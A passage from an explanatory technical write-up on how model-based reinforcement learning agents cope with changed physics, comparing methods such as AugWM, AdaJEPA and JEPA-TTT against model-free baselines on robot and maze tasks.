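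*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on unseen levels of seven Procgen games. Its full method, IMAC, trains the policy more often on the imagined situations it can learn most from. IMAC beat the model-free methods by 17% to 48%, depending on the game. Averaged across the games, behavioural cloning scored 3.91, a policy trained in the same kind of world model without this selection scored 4.03, and IMAC scored 4.99. Most of the improvement over behavioural cloning therefore came from selecting which situations to train on.

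Policies trained with a learned world model can also fail badly when the physics changes. *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (Ball, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports that changed dynamics can reduce the performance of existing methods by up to 90%. Ball, Lu and colleagues trained MOPO, which learns a world model, on recordings of one HalfCheetah and varied the robot's mass and joint damping at test time. With a light body and little damping, MOPO's return was often below 1,000, which meant the robot was failing to run. This is direct evidence that learning a world model is not enough to prevent the drop.

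Their remedy, AugWM, deliberately distorts the dynamics during policy training. If the current state is s and the next state is s′, the change is δ = s′ − s. AugWM replaces the next state with

s + z × δ

where z contains a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 for each number in the state. The policy receives z as an extra input, so it can learn a different response to each distortion. On the cart, a model learned at b = 1 would in effect let the policy practise with every b from 0.5 to 1.5, and the policy could learn to push by −x/z.

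At deployment, z is unknown, so AugWM estimates it. It fits a simple linear model to the current episode to learn how the state actually changes, and uses the old world model to predict how the state would have changed under the old dynamics. Dividing the first change by the second gives z. If the cart moves by −1.5 where the old model predicts −1, then z = 1.5. The estimation needs no rewards and restarts in every episode.

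Ball and colleagues tested AugWM with the inferred z and with a neutral z of 1, the value for unchanged dynamics. The table shows average returns. In the last two rows, one body part of the HalfCheetah is 25% larger or smaller in mass and width.

| Test robots | MOPO | AugWM, neutral z | AugWM, inferred z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, changed mass and damping | 1,634 | 1,715 | 1,804 |
| Ant, one crippled leg | 1,370 | 1,572 | 1,680 |
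| Ant, two crippled legs | 700 | 697 | 795 |
| HalfCheetah, larger body part | 4,891 | 5,194 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah, smaller body part | 5,151 | 5,488 | 5,263 |

When body parts were changed, which is the case closest to V-D4RL, training under distorted dynamics raised the return by about 6%, but inferring z removed most of that gain. Ball and colleagues suggest that scaling each change in state may not reproduce the effect of a different limb, or that the linear model was too simple.

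AugWM also waited 300 steps before using its estimate and kept the estimate within a narrow range, from 0.93 to 1.07. On the cart with b = 1.5, the policy would receive 1.07 instead of 1.5, and each step would multiply the position by −0.40. This is only a small improvement over the fixed policy u = −x, which multiplies the position by −0.5.

Better inference of z might improve performance. On a HalfCheetah with 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, a policy trained with the true distortion as z outperformed one that had learned online on the heavier robot for 100,000 steps, even though the starting states and rewards came from the original robot. Old recordings can therefore be very useful if the dynamics are corrected accurately.

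Other researchers put the context into the world model itself. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) gave Dreamer's model the true context, such as a robot's mass, and the resulting policies generalised better to unseen values. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) inferred the context from a short history of observations and actions. They argue that Dreamer's ordinary memory has to hold the robot's motion, noise and context together, so it can lose or delay the evidence about the physics. Their separate context encoder improved performance by up to 96.4% over methods without context information. When the test values lay outside the training range, it often beat methods that received the true context.

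### Updating the model after a lasting change

A planner can also keep training its model after deployment, because the observed outcome of each action provides a training target for the model's prediction. AdaJEPA makes one small update after each round of planning, using up to five recent transitions, and restores the original model at the end of the episode. In the unseen 8-by-8 mazes, updating the default layers raised success from 53.3% to 66.0% with one planning algorithm and from 49.3% to 55.3% with the other. With the best choice of layers, success reached 78.7% and 70.7%.

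AdaJEPA's experiments also changed the agent's physics while keeping the maze layout the same. Without updates, the planner succeeded 82.7% and 84.0% of the time under the original physics, 77.3% and 82.0% with a fifth of the mass, and 77.3% and 76.0% with 20 times the damping. These losses of 2 to 8 percentage points are small for such large changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may infer the new physics from its three-frame history. The task also leaves room for error, because a force still moves the agent in roughly the intended direction and the planner has up to 20 rounds to correct its course.

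In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied harsher changes. They trained world models on 3,000 episodes from each of four tasks, then made two changes per task to how actions affected the environment. In PushT, where a disc pushes a block, one change rotated the disc's movements by 90 degrees and the other rotated the block's response to contact. In Two-Room, the direction of movement shifted by up to 75 degrees depending on position. In Reacher, the changes rotated the motor commands of a two-jointed arm, and in OGBench-Cube they mixed or delayed a robot arm's commands. None of the changes altered how the scene looked.

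JEPA-TTT has an encoder that turns images into features, a predictor that estimates the next features from recent features and actions, and a reward network that scores them. After the change, it updates only the predictor:

1. The planner compares 256 candidate action sequences, refines the best ones over six rounds and carries out the first five actions.
2. The encoder converts the new images into features, which become the targets for the predictor.
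3. The method stores the new transitions and trains the predictor on a random batch of everything stored since deployment, reducing the squared difference between predicted and observed features.
4. The planner uses the updated predictor for its next decision, and the updates carry over to later episodes.

The reward network stays fixed and the method receives no rewards after deployment, so any improvement has to come from better predictions. The table shows scores from 0 to 1. For reference, the last column gives the return of a new model trained on 3,000 episodes of the changed dynamics.

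| Change | Frozen model, old dynamics | Frozen model, new dynamics | Updated model, best score | Model trained on new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, action rotation | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PushT, contact rotation | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Two-Room, wave pattern | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two-Room, grid pattern | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reacher, joint phase | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
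| Reacher, harmonic | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| OGBench-Cube, mixed commands | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OGBench-Cube, delayed commands | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The frozen planner lost 61% of its score, about twice DrQ+BC's relative drop in V-D4RL, though the changes were too different for a direct comparison. Models trained on the new dynamics averaged 0.76, more than the 0.68 that the original models scored on the old dynamics, so the whole average drop is a failure to generalise rather than an effect of harder dynamics. V-D4RL does not separate these two causes.

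Updating raised the mean score from 0.27 to 0.68, which closed about five sixths of the gap with the models trained on the new dynamics. The new mean matches the original 0.68 partly by coincidence, because PushT ended well above its original score while Reacher recovered only part of its loss. The scores after updating are the best from checks made every 50 episodes. The average over all 500 episodes of updating was 0.57.

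The predictor's error fell by an average of 83%. As a control, Zhang and colleagues continued training for 500 episodes under the original dynamics, and the mean score barely changed (0.679 before, 0.691 at best). Extra training alone therefore does not explain the improvement under the new dynamics.

The model needed to keep its updates between episodes. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, a model that kept them scored 0.73, while one that was reset after each episode scored 0.29. AdaJEPA, adapted to these tasks, scored 0.30. The updates within a single episode may be enough to adjust to a new maze, but they were far too few to relearn what an action does.

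This recovery is not zero-shot, since it used 500 episodes containing 25,000 simulator steps, or 150,000 in PushT, while DrQ+BC had no experience of walkers A and H. A model-free policy that kept learning with PPO for the same 500 episodes reached only 0.31, even though it received the true rewards. But PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, so a method that reuses stored data, such as DrQ-v2, would be a fairer comparison.

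### Is it the model, the planning or the updating?

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated some of these effects in MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model and uses it to search through possible actions. Planning helped most during training. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero 100%, a version with almost no planning had a median score of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to improve the training targets raised this to 68.5%. On unseen mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, planning could make up for small differences from the training mazes if the model was good enough, but planning alone did not generalise strongly.

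That is consistent with the robot experiments. A world model alone offers little protection, as MOPO's failures show. Planning helps when the change is visible and the model's predictions still hold, as in PLDM's mazes. When actions have new effects that the camera cannot show, most of the benefit comes from updating. A world model makes updating easy because it can learn from any transition, without a reward or an example of good behaviour.

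For the walker, a latent planner trained on B, C, F and G could be tested on A and H, first with its model frozen and then with the model updated on new transitions. DrQ+BC should receive the same transitions, so that the planner doesn't benefit from extra data. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. JEPA-TTT might need changes for this test, because its encoder stays fixed and longer legs alter the image as well as the physics.
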